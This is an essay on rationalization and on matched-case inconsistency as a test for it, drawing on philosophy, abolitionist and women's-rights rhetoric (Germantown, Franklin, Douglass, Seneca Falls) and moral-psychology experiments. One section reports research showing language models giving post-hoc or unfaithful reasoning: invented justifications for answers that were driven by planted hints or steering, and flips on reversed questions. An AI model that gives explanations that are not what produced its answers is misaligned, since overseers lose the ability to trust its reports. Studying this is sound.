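# Inconsistency across cases as a test for rationalized values in people and language models

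## What is a rationalized value, and why might inconsistency reveal it?

A manager has two employees who come in late most mornings and deliver equal results. One is a friend, and the manager lets the lateness pass "because results matter". The other, a rival for the manager's next promotion, gets a written warning. The excuse sounds reasonable on its own, but results can't explain why the manager treated the two employees differently, because their results were the same.

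This is rationalization, which means giving a reason for a verdict that was actually decided by something the reason leaves out. A stated value is a principle that a person affirms when asked or cites to defend a verdict, such as the manager's "results matter." It is rationalized when it did not produce the verdict it is used to defend.

In this example, an observer could catch the manager rationalizing by changing a detail that the manager's reason makes irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. Critics of slavery and of women's subordination argued this way, psychologists built experiments on the same idea, and researchers now run such experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

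### What settled the verdict

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how people rationalize. A person favours a conclusion because of some factor that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest or racial bias. The person then looks for a justification, and the same factor makes them more willing to accept a weak one. The justification never mentions the factor. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices and walks off, telling herself that a man who can't count shouldn't be selling papers, that he sold her wet ones last week, and that everybody keeps wrong change anyway. They stipulate that she would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen someone else keep the $20.

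Under this definition, even a sound justification can be a rationalization, as Schwitzgebel (2007) had already argued in *What is "Rationalization"?*. The manager may well be right that results matter more than punctuality. A reason also doesn't count as a rationalization just because it came after the conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a reader who looks for the flaw in a study by an ice-cream makers' lobby claiming that ice cream prolongs life. That reader also starts from the conclusion, but has good grounds for distrusting the study.

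Rationalizing differs from lying. A manager who knows that friendship drove the decision but tells head office that results did is lying. For Schwitzgebel and Ellis, a rationalizer must be at least minimally sincere, accepting the justification if only weakly and for the moment. How sincere rationalizers are is disputed. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, models the rationalizer as a pretender, who acts as if truth were guiding the deliberation while the evidence only partly constrains it. On his account, rationalizing is fairly close to lying. Inconsistency won't show which of the two is happening, since the liar and the rationalizer would both excuse the friend and warn the rival.

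Unlike rationalization, an honest error should end once the facts are corrected. If the manager misread the rival's sales figures, seeing the right ones should lead the manager to withdraw the warning. A manager who thinks the friend deserves a warning too, but can't face writing it, suffers from weakness of will, because the manager applies the principle in judging the friend but fails to act on it.

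### Why psychologists expect people to do this

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that in moral judgment the verdict usually comes first and the reasons follow. His opening example is a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong. They cite inbreeding, then emotional damage, though the story rules out both. Many end by saying that they can't explain it but just know. On Haidt's model, a quick intuition causes the judgment, and reasoning starts when somebody demands a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge. In interviews he cites about offensive but harmless acts, people's emotional reactions predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did.

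Haidt offered his model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, because much of his evidence came from outside moral judgment. He also allowed that reasoning can produce a verdict, though he thought this was rarer.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how a person can do this and still feel fair. She distinguished wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion, she argued, can't simply adopt it. They search memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and draw the conclusion only if they can make a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that the search was lopsided. With a different goal they would probably have found different rules, and they might even be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions. This makes the inconsistency test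 promising, because the manager can cite "results matter" on Monday and "rules are rules" on Tuesday, and feel objective both times.

Kunda also reports that critics in the 1970s showed that prior beliefs and expectations could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning, without any motives. That is one reason to define rationalization by what determined the verdict and to leave open whether a motive was involved.

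Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization is useful. Instinct, habit and social norms drive much of behaviour, and they carry information that deliberate reasoning lacks. For example, an infant with no belief about heights crawls to a drop and pulls back by instinct. If the infant then concludes "heights are dangerous", the conclusion is true, even though it isn't why the infant pulled back. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, which helps on average but not every time. His subject is mainly the rationalization of actions, but the idea extends to values that begin as rationalizations and can later determine judgments. The manager may invent "results matter" for a friend's sake, come to believe it, and excuse the next rival too.

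Several psychologists and philosophers replied that Cushman claimed too much. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) disputes that rationalization is mostly right on average. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, re-examined the effect sizes in the experiments. In a study where people came to like a holiday destination more after being tricked into thinking they had chosen it, the shift was about 1% of the scale, compared with 11 to 13% in classic experiments from the 1950s. Stafford also doubts the famous study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the pair on the right, and gave reasons other than position. He suggests that an impossible question invites an implausible answer. His complaint seems fair for measurements of this kind, because we can learn little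 from small shifts on a rating scale about how often a rationalization decides an everyday moral verdict.

### The inference, step by step

1. The speaker cites a principle P for a verdict. (Results matter, so the lateness is no problem.)
2. P makes some feature F irrelevant. (If results decide, it makes no difference whose friend the employee is.)
3. Someone changes F and leaves everything else alone.
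4. The verdict changes.
5. So P, as stated, did not settle the verdict.

Let *r* stand for everything relevant under P and *f* for the feature P leaves out. If P settled the verdict *V*(*r*, *f*), the verdict would depend only on *r*, so *V*(*r*, friend) would equal *V*(*r*, rival). They differ, so *V* depends on something besides *r*.

The conclusion doesn't show which verdict was wrong, since the manager may have been too soft on the friend or too hard on the rival. It also doesn't show why F made a difference.

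Step 2 is the most likely to fail. People state their principles in shorthand, and "results matter" may be short for "results matter, unless I have already spoken to you about this twice". If the manager had spoken to the rival twice, the cases never matched. *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) raises a more general version of this worry. People can be sincerely trying to do right while the situation changes which principle they apply, or what a principle requires. For a parent, "do no harm" sometimes means comfort and sometimes means tough love. The paper concludes that inconsistency across situations need not be a sign of bias, error, hypocrisy or weakness. Step 4 can also mislead, for instance when the judge would have answered the identical question differently if asked again.

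Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two questions that closely fit this inference. Would the person have stayed about as confident if this justification had not been available? Would the person have found the justification good enough without the preference? Changing F is a practical way to test the second question, because it shows whether "results matter" still sounds sufficient once the friendship is removed. They treat both questions as ways to detect rationalization, not as a definition of it, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds an argument that would have convinced anyone.

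### Reframing, role swap and matched cases

Researchers call two cases matched when they are alike in every respect that the stated value treats as relevant. A flip is a change of verdict between matched cases. There are three common ways to build a matched pair.

**Reframing** presents the same case in different words, in a different order, or from a different point of view. For example, the manager could hear about the late mornings before the results, and then hear about them in the reverse order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) cites research in which the order of presentation affected people's moral verdicts, including those of professional philosophers.

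A **role swap** makes the parties exchange places, or lets the other party tell the story. Suppose Dana kept extra change from a seller and defended it by saying "everybody keeps wrong change." In the swapped case, she hands over a twenty by mistake and the seller keeps it. If she calls that stealing, her stated reason did not settle her first verdict.

Simple matched cases use two different people or events. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), who asked participants to assess Black and White college applicants who were strong in either test scores or school achievement. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores as more important when the Black applicant had low test scores, and school achievement as more important when the Black applicant was weaker in that area. Each ranking is defensible, but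 the way it changed with the applicant's race invites suspicion.

### What changes when the speaker is a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Developers first fit the function to an enormous quantity of writing, which yields a model that can continue almost any text. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Post-training strongly influences which values a model affirms when a user asks.

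The program usually picks the next token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. One changed answer therefore means very little, and researchers ask each question many times. Within a session, the model receives the conversation so far as part of its input, but a new session starts without it unless the developer or user has added a memory feature that carries text over. Without such a feature, a researcher can put the two halves of a matched pair to the same model in separate sessions with no risk that it recalls the first half, which is hard to arrange with a person.

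Whether a language model can rationalize depends on the definition. An earlier draft of the philosophical definition, in *a theory of rationalization* (2015), requires that the person believe the claim and accept the justification, so applying it to models means first deciding whether they believe anything. The definition used here needs only a verdict, a reason, and a fact about what settled the verdict. *Recon* (2026), a technical paper on predicting what users will do, also defines rationalization without reference to motive. It treats reasoning as the process that led to an act, and rationalization as an explanation generated from the act. If someone orders orange juice, "I was thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but we can't tell from that which one led to it.

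A model that has to explain an answer it has already given is in this position. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes the explanation as a further output, conditioned on text that includes the answer, and not a trace of the model's internal activations. The explanation may still be correct, but sometimes researchers know it isn't because they planted the cause of the answer themselves. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Einstein normally appears in about 99% of answers to a question about the 20th century. When a hint against him is inserted into the model's reasoning, the model leaves him out and says it did so because he did most of his work before the 20th century.

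Many models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the answer and sometimes helps to cause it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that asking models for a rationale first changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices in a housing experiment. In other cases, the answer is already present in the model before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict the final answers of five small models from their internal activations just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.99 on questions about whether some social behaviour is acceptable, but 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the opposite answer, the models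 often switched to it, and some produced a false premise to support it, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

An answer reached before the reasoning is written is not necessarily rationalized, though, because the considerations the text goes on to cite may have settled it. To find out, one has to vary the question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in the run they print it reasons correctly from the hemispheres. The correct answer to the reversed question is Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs, now arguing that "south of" means little between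 continents.

Gemini's answers about the river seem to reflect a lean toward Yes or No that comes with the form of the question, rather than a preference about the river's location. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the new wording may instead have changed which facts the model recalled, and that those facts may then have produced the answer. By their strict criteria, the share of question pairs showing this pattern ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, both now old models. Post-training can't be the whole cause, since a Llama model without it showed the pattern slightly more often (3.25% of pairs) than a closely related model with it (2.09%).

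Step 2 is easy for comparisons like these because the researchers could discard any pair of questions that could both get the same answer without contradiction. But people who disagree about a moral question often also disagree about whether two cases match.

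## How did critics of slavery and of women's subordination use double standards, and did it work?

People argued over whether two moral cases were alike long before psychologists ran experiments on the question. In April 1688, four German settlers at Germantown, outside Philadelphia, petitioned their fellow Quakers to give up slavery. The Quakers, a Protestant sect, were pacifists, and many had come to Pennsylvania to escape persecution, but some of them owned slaves.

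### The Germantown petition

In the National Park Service's transcript, *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, the petitioners begin by asking readers to put themselves in the slaves' place and consider whether they would want to be sold or enslaved for life. They remind readers how frightened people at sea become when they sight a strange ship, fearing that it is Turkish and that its crew will sell them in Turkey. The petitioners ask why this is better when Christians do it. They think it is worse, since most of the Africans came against their will and many had been stolen.

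The petitioners' stated value is the golden rule, that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. They add that it applies "macking no difference of what generation, descent or Colour they are", which rules out colour in advance as a reason for treating people differently. They do accept wrongdoing as a reason, writing that everyone should have liberty of the body except evildoers, "wch is an other case".

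They then apply other principles that Quakers already held. Quakers condemn theft, so they should not buy stolen people. They want liberty of conscience, so they should also support liberty of the body. They forbid adultery, yet some slaveholders take wives from their husbands and give them to other men. The critics also ask whether these peaceful masters would take up the sword if the slaves rose up, and whether the slaves don't have as much right to fight for their freedom as the masters have to keep them enslaved.

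Finally, the four men ask anyone who thinks slavery is right to explain what gives Christians the liberty to keep slaves, which they say nobody had yet done. Nobody answered them. The monthly meeting called the matter too weighty to "meddle with" and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting, which declined to take a stand. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* attributes this to the members' commercial and personal ties with slaveholders. Although the petition exposed the double standard clearly, it changed nothing that year, and Philadelphia's yearly meeting did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776, 88 years later.

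### Franklin's Algerian official

In February 1790 the Pennsylvania abolition society petitioned the first United States Congress to do all it could against slavery. The petition, signed by the society's president, Benjamin Franklin, asked Congress to remove "this inconsistency from the character of the American people". *Quaker Petition on Slavery (1790)* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints parts of the debate. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts told the House that he never thought about the slave trade without asking how he would feel if he, his children or his friends were in the slaves' position. James Jackson of Georgia asked the petitioners whether they had the money to pay for the slaves, and whether they thought they understood the rights of mankind better than other people.

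Franklin answered Jackson with a parody, *On the Slave-Trade*, a letter to a newspaper dated 23 March 1790 and published less than a month before his death. Writing as "Historicus", he says Jackson's speech reminds him of one given about a century earlier by Sidi Mehemet Ibrahim, a member of the governing council of Algiers. Franklin invented both Ibrahim and the speech, which opposes a sect's petition to abolish piracy and the enslavement of Christians.

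The table below compares the two speakers. Jackson's first three arguments come from the summary in *Benjamin Franklin and Slavery*, a post on the history blog Corsairs and Captives. The other three come from the February debate, which Empire and American Religion's *Congressional debate over an anti-slavery petition* (2026) also excerpts.

| | Jackson, on Africans in America | Ibrahim, on Christians in Algiers |
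|---|---|---|
| Labour | The southern states can't grow their crops without slaves | Who else will farm in this hot climate? |
| Life at home | Africa has slavery too, so they are no worse off here | Despots rule much of Europe, and England forces sailors onto its warships |
| After freedom | Former slaves and owners could never live together in peace | They won't adopt our religion or manners, and won't work unless forced |
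| Compensation | Can the petitioners pay for them? | Can the state, or the petitioners, repay the owners? |
| Scripture | The Bible permits slavery from beginning to end | The Koran tells slaves to serve their masters cheerfully |
| Public order | Raising the subject invites civil discord | Freeing them would provoke insurrections |

As a test, the parody works like this.

1. Jackson defends American slavery. Planters need the labour, owners would lose their property, and the slaves are no worse off than they would be at home.
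2. These reasons leave out who the slaves are. They would hold for any people whose labour a hot country had come to depend on.
3. Franklin changes who enslaves whom, and keeps the reasons.
4. His readers condemn slavery in Algiers. They hardly had to imagine the case, because Algerian corsairs had captured two American ships in 1785 and still held some of the sailors.
5. So those reasons can't be what makes American slavery acceptable to them.

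Readers have to do step 4 themselves. Franklin doesn't report what Jackson thought about Algiers, so the letter shows that Jackson was inconsistent only if he would have condemned Ibrahim, which seems very likely but isn't stated. Some of the arguments also match less closely than others. A Christian who defends slavery from the Bible can answer that the Bible is true and the Koran isn't, but he has no similar answer for the arguments about the price of land or the cost of compensation.

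Jackson could also have answered that Africans are inferior, but Franklin prepared for this too. Ibrahim thinks that Muslims deserve more compassion than "Christian Dogs", and that the captives are too ignorant to govern themselves if freed. Because owners in both places despise the people they own, readers have a reason to distrust the claim of inferiority when an owner makes it, though the parallel doesn't refute the claim.

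Franklin also suggests a motive, self-interest, which the swap alone can't show. His council resolves that the injustice of enslaving Christians is "at best problematical", while the state's interest in continuing is clear. Franklin supports his hypothesis by pointing out that men in similar circumstances use the same arguments even when they are far apart.

Jackson's own words offer some support. In February he cited scripture, the slaveholding republics of Greece and feudal Europe. He then said, "But suppose all this to have been wrong", and argued that raising the subject was bad policy anyway. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether a person would have stayed as confident without the justification, and Jackson's second argument suggests that he would have. This isn't proof of rationalization, because an honest debater with several good reasons also argues this way.

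The petitioners got very little. The House voted 43 to 14 to send the petition to a committee, then weakened the committee's report. As Gillman and colleagues describe, members removed a promise to advance the petitioners' humane aims wherever Congress had the power, but kept a resolution that Congress could not free slaves. Congress restricted the international slave trade in steps from 1794 and banned it in 1808, the first year the Constitution allowed. Meanwhile, *Empire and American Religion* notes, the trade inside the United States grew.

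### The Declaration of Independence as a stated value

Other critics already had a comparable case in the American Revolution. In 1776 the colonists had justified their break with Britain by declaring that all men are created equal and that governments need the consent of the governed. Anyone the new country excluded could hold it to those principles.

In July 1848 a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, adopted a Declaration of Sentiments. Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who did most of the drafting, kept much of the wording of the Declaration of Independence, but wrote that "all men and women are created equal" and replaced King George with man as the tyrant. The colonists had complained that Britain taxed them without their consent. Stanton complained that the government taxed single women's property while denying them the vote, and that a husband owned even the wages his wife earned.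 If consent matters for the reason the colonists gave, it is hard to see why it should matter only for men.

The grievances include a double standard in the usual modern sense. The signers complain that man has given the world "a different code of morals for men and women", so that conduct which drives a woman out of society counts for little in a man. This is a simple matched case in which the act stays the same and the sex changes. The signers were not entirely consistent themselves. They held that everyone is equal, but they also protested that women lacked rights which the law gave to "the most ignorant and degraded men", natives and foreigners alike.

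Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become a newspaper editor, attended the convention and spoke for women's right to vote. On 5 July 1852 he gave a speech about Independence Day to an antislavery audience in Rochester, New York. He praised the founders and their principles, then asked what the holiday could mean to a slave. He spent much of the rest of the speech comparing similar cases that Americans treated differently. They had fought a war over a threepenny tax on tea, he said, yet took the last farthing from Black labourers. They held banquets for refugees from European tyranny but hunted down people who fled slavery in America.

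The most careful part of the speech answers the objection that slaves are different. Douglass says he won't argue that the slave is a man, because slaveholders already admit it in their laws. By his count, Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a Black man committed them, but only two of those if a white man did. Laws also forbade teaching slaves to read, and nobody makes laws like these for animals. Legislators treated slaves as responsible, rational beings when punishing them, but as property when deciding their rights. Douglass therefore tests the excuse itself for consistency. If the slave's nature is the relevant difference, it should also matter in the criminal courts.

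He did not expect to win anyone over by proving this. He told the audience that the moment needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument". His listeners already knew the principle and the facts, and he was trying to make the conflict between the two harder to tolerate.

### Three ways to answer the charge

Someone who condemns one case and excuses a matching one can revise the verdict, point to a relevant difference, or give up the principle. People responded in all three ways, and each response is evidence about the value they had professed.

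John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman, came to condemn the slave trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious while he worked in the trade and had no scruples about it. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He published his confession in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage as a captain. A revision like this is the best sign that a principle had some influence on a person, since the person changed the verdict to fit the principle. But Newton had been a Christian all along, and believing in the golden rule had not stopped him from trading in slaves. By 1788 he no longer made his living from slaves, and respectable people around him were denouncing the trade, so we can't tell how much of the change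 was due to the principle.

Most defenders of slavery replied that the cases differed. In the 1790 debate Thomas Tucker of South Carolina warned that the petition would raise false hopes among slaves, who "could not reason on the subject as more enlightened men would". Theories of racial inferiority turned remarks like this into a doctrine. Such a reply leaves the value untested until critics ask whether the difference is real and whether the speaker lets it count in other cases. Abraham Lincoln asked the second question in a private note that editors usually date to about 1854. He wrote that if lighter skin gives a man the right to enslave a darker one, then the first man you meet with fairer skin than yours may enslave you, and if superior intellect gives the right, so may the first man cleverer than you. Hardly any slaveholders would have accepted those conclusions, so neither colour nor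 intellect, as stated, was the principle they followed.

Joseph Bradley, a Supreme Court justice, used the same kind of reply against women. On 14 April 1873, in the *Slaughter-House Cases*, he dissented in favour of a group of butchers, arguing that the right to follow any lawful calling is among a citizen's most valuable rights. The next day, in *Bradwell v. Illinois*, he agreed that Illinois could refuse to let Myra Bradwell practise law because she was a woman. He justified the difference by citing women's natural timidity and delicacy, and their God-given role as wives and mothers. He admitted that many women never marry, but treated them as exceptions to a general rule. Illinois barred unmarried women from practising law too, so the duties of wives and mothers could not fully explain the ban. When a proposed difference applies to only some of the people a verdict covers, it probably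 isn't the reason for the verdict.

Unlike Tucker, Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, stopped professing the founders' principle. In a speech at Savannah in March 1861, he conceded that Jefferson and most of the leading founders had believed slavery to be wrong in principle. He said they were mistaken because they assumed that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on "exactly the opposite idea". He granted that the abolitionists' conclusions would be "logical and just" if their premise were true. Stephens was also claiming a difference between the races, but he gave up the principle when it conflicted with slavery, which suggests that it had never had much influence on his politics.

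George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, went further. In *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857), he rejected equality and free labour altogether. He argued that slavery suits working people of any race, because a master has to feed a slave in sickness and old age while a factory owner owes his workers nothing beyond their wages. Franklin's parody doesn't work against this view, because Fitzhugh would accept that enslaving white Christians could be right in principle. He avoided the charge of inconsistency by adopting a worse principle, and a test of consistency can't show that the principle is wrong. But he also assured his white readers that the South need never enslave white people because it already had Black slaves, which casts doubt on whether he really thought slavery benefited workers.

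### Did catching the inconsistency change minds?

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think that arguments of this kind help to explain moral change in general. They set out their account in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) and developed it in *A Better Ape* (2022). *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) explains it in detail in order to criticize it. In what Campbell and Kumar call consistency reasoning, someone notices that they judge two cases differently even though they consider the cases alike in the ways that matter. People dislike this inconsistency. They can either accept it and give up the claim to have a good reason for either verdict, or revise whichever verdict is harder to defend.

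This process can also lead people to revise their views in the wrong direction. A slaveholder who noticed the conflict could decide that the Algerians were right too. Kumar and Campbell therefore add two conditions. People need accurate beliefs about the groups concerned, such as what women can do when allowed to, or how much harm racism causes. They also need institutions in which they can reason together. The first condition addresses defenders like Tucker and Bradley, because someone who learns that a supposed difference is false can no longer use it as a justification. Kumar and Campbell argue that changes made through this kind of reasoning last longer than those that come from fashion or from copying prestigious people, and they apply the account to abolition, the decline of racism and homophobia, and women's equality.

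Rehren and Blunden reply that nobody knows whether any of this happened. They question the claim that reasoning directly causes moral progress, meaning that large numbers of people reasoned their way to better beliefs. They leave open an indirect role, in which a few people reason their way to a new view and it spreads by other means, such as law, rhetoric or conformity.

Rehren and Blunden begin with the psychological evidence. To show that consistency reasoning changes minds in general, Campbell and Kumar cite three papers on order effects, in which people judge a runaway-trolley dilemma differently depending on which version they saw first. None of this research was designed to measure consistency reasoning, other researchers explain the same effects in other ways, and trolley dilemmas have little to do with equality. The effects can also be small. In the study that Rehren and Blunden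 examine most closely, the order of the cases moved the average answer by half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than ceasing to believe that slavery is just. Small shifts could add up over a lifetime, but only if people reason about such matters often and the shifts persist. Rehren and Blunden found no studies that measure either.

The historical evidence has different problems. To show that more accurate beliefs about Black people led individuals to oppose slavery, a historian would need evidence that the same individuals changed their beliefs first and their views on slavery afterward. It isn't enough to show that facts became more available. The internet has made far more science accessible in recent decades without much improving what the average person knows about it. Something else, such as schooling, prosperity or pressure to conform, could have produced both changes.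 Even if learning the facts did cause the moral change, it might have done so through sympathy or shame. In research on contact between groups, feelings such as reduced anxiety and greater empathy seem to explain the drop in prejudice better than added knowledge does.

Even for Newton, whose life we know a good deal about, we can't tell whether consistency reasoning changed his mind. He changed after the movement had begun, which fits both a man who finally took the golden rule seriously and one who went along with his friends. We know much less about the millions who left no memoirs. Rehren and Blunden say that the evidence should not move us in either direction on whether consistency reasoning worked. This seems right to me as an assessment of mass persuasion, but it leaves the indirect route open, since a campaign often starts with a handful of people like the four at Germantown.

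Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, defend a larger role for argument. They accept that people use principles to rationalize, reading a principle strictly to condemn what they dislike and loosely to excuse what benefits them. But they argue that comparing particular cases is a different way of reasoning, which ordinary people use all the time, as when a parent asks a child who has stolen a toy how she would like it if someone did that to her. They expect it to work slowly and through discussion with others. Their main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for its hatred of gay people. Strangers on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs and became her friends, and she left the church in 2012. She credits their kindness with making her listen, but thinks that without the arguments she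 might never have changed.

Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against slavery and duelling were well known long before either ended. Kumar and May reply that such arguments can take decades to work, so the delay is no objection to their theory. But this makes the theory hard to test, because it is hard to tell whether an argument took a century to work or something else ended the practice. Kumar and May also rely on the trolley order effects, so Rehren and Blunden's complaint about that evidence applies to them too.

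Exposing a double standard can also have effects without changing anyone's private opinion. The Germantown petitioners warned that slavery was giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Holland and Germany, and that some people would not emigrate there because of it. *Moral change* (Heng, 2024) recounts Appiah's view that the desire for honour helped end duelling in England and foot-binding in China, and helped turn ordinary people against Atlantic slavery. People who care about their reputation may drop a practice because it has become embarrassing to defend, whatever they privately think of it.

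The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument alone could have changed people's minds about slavery. Anderson (2015) studies the American abolitionists and concludes that traditional arguments, including the golden rule, did little against moral biases entrenched by racism and inequality. People with power over others are badly placed to judge what they owe them, and imagining a role swap doesn't change who has the power. She wants ways to correct that bias, and "experiments in living", in which people try a different arrangement and see how it goes. She thinks social movements help by contesting old norms and living by new ones.

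Practice can settle questions that a role swap can't. Franklin's Ibrahim claims that people accustomed to slavery won't work unless forced, and Jackson claimed that former slaves and owners could never live in peace. Franklin could make these claims look self-serving in a newspaper, but he couldn't show there that they were false, as a society without slavery could. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) points out that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery ended, and that the freed people's fights over its terms shaped what everyone came to understand by freedom. Kumar and May reply that a working alternative is part of the reasoning, because it removes an objection to the moral argument. This leaves the two sides fairly close, since both agree that argument needed practice to succeed and they differ only over how much credit each deserves.

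Force played a large part in making that experiment possible in the United States. Tucker told the House in 1790 that the southern states would never submit to a general emancipation "without a civil war", and it took one to end slavery there in 1865. That was thirteen years after Douglass's speech and 177 years after the Germantown petition. The women of Seneca Falls asked for the vote in 1848, and the Constitution guaranteed it to women in 1920.

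## What have matched-case experiments shown about people?

Franklin never learned how Jackson would have judged the slaveholders of Algiers. A psychologist with enough volunteers can get around this problem by randomly assigning half of them to judge one of two matched cases and the other half to judge its match. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. If their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail caused the difference.

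Psychologists call this separate evaluation, because nobody sees the match of the case they are judging. In joint evaluation, the same person sees both. The choice of method can change people's answers even to simple questions. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from earlier research on job offers. One job pays you and similar candidates $75,000 each, and another pays you $85,000 and the others $95,000. People who see one offer at a time tend to think better of the equal one, but people who see both tend to prefer the one that pays them more.

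### Chip Ellsworth and Tyrone Payton

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether Americans choose their moral principles to suit their politics. They used two principles that philosophers have long contrasted. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, so killing one person to save a hundred can be right. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they would produce better results.

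Uhlmann and colleagues first needed a detail that people would agree is irrelevant. They asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm that person for a greater good. Most said that race (87%) and nationality (87%) should not count, while fewer ruled out the victim's health (51%) or age (38%). Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ. The survey gave Uhlmann and colleagues evidence that most people like their participants would accept their cases as matched, which Franklin had to assume of his readers when he compared Georgia with Algiers.

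In Study 1a by Uhlmann and colleagues, 88 Irvine students read about a man who throws a large stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version, the stranger is Tyrone Payton and the people in the bus belong to the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he is Chip Ellsworth III and they belong to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated how justified and how moral the act was. They also rated three general statements, including one that it is sometimes necessary to allow an innocent person's death to save a larger number. The researchers averaged the five answers into one consequentialism score.

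Liberal students scored higher when Chip died than when Tyrone died (p = .002). The more conservative students scored about the same for both men, but they were conservative only relative to the sample, whose average was left of centre. Uhlmann and colleagues think that liberals' strong dislike of anti-Black prejudice made them recoil from sacrificing a Black man. The general statements name nobody, so the victim's name should not affect how much people agree with them. But the score combines those statements with the verdict on the killing, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

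The two versions also differed in who was saved. Study 1b removed that difference by having 176 students and members of the public judge a man who throws a dying passenger, named Chip or Tyrone, off an overloaded lifeboat. Liberals again accepted Chip's death more readily (p = .02), and the more conservative participants again showed no reliable difference. Uhlmann and colleagues asked the members of the public whether a victim of another race would have changed their answer, and 92% said no. However, the names may suggest wealth as well as race. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich, and liberals may have minded a rich man's death less.

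Study 3 tested for the same effect in conservatives. Early in the Iraq War, 144 students read about commanders who attack enemy leaders knowing that innocent civilians may die. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths when Americans killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones (p = .01). Liberals showed no reliable difference. Because the attackers changed along with the victims, a conservative could reply that the Americans were fighting for a just cause and the insurgents weren't, which is a relevant difference on many views of war. Students who called a victim's nationality irrelevant could give this reply without contradicting themselves.

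Study 4 used a technique called priming to try to create the preference, instead of relying on people's existing politics. Ninety-two students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or words such as "diversity" and "equal". They then read the war stories. The patriotic words made students more accepting of Iraqi deaths (4.17 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale) but made no reliable difference for American deaths. If it held up, this result would be the best evidence that the preference came first and the principle followed. But many well-known priming effects have since failed when other laboratories tried to repeat them, so it deserves little weight.

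The p-values are another reason for caution. The main test in each of the first four experiments was whether the effect of the victim depended on the participant's politics, and in Study 4 it was whether that effect depended on the words. The p-values were .03, .03, .032, below .01 and .05. Five tests of a real effect of decent size should usually produce some much smaller values. When most are just under .05, the usual threshold for significance, one possible explanation is that weaker results went unreported. Independent replications in this field have had mixed results. Of ten other moral-judgment effects in the project that Schweinsberg (2015) describes, six held up fully and two received no support.

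### What joint evaluation conceals

The liberals might have defended the difference. Someone who believes that a Black man's life should weigh more because of past injustice wouldn't consider the two cases matched. Uhlmann and colleagues tested this possibility in Study 2 by giving 38 Irvine students both trolley stories, in random order and on separate pages, and telling them not to turn back. If the students thought race was relevant, they should have judged the two killings differently.

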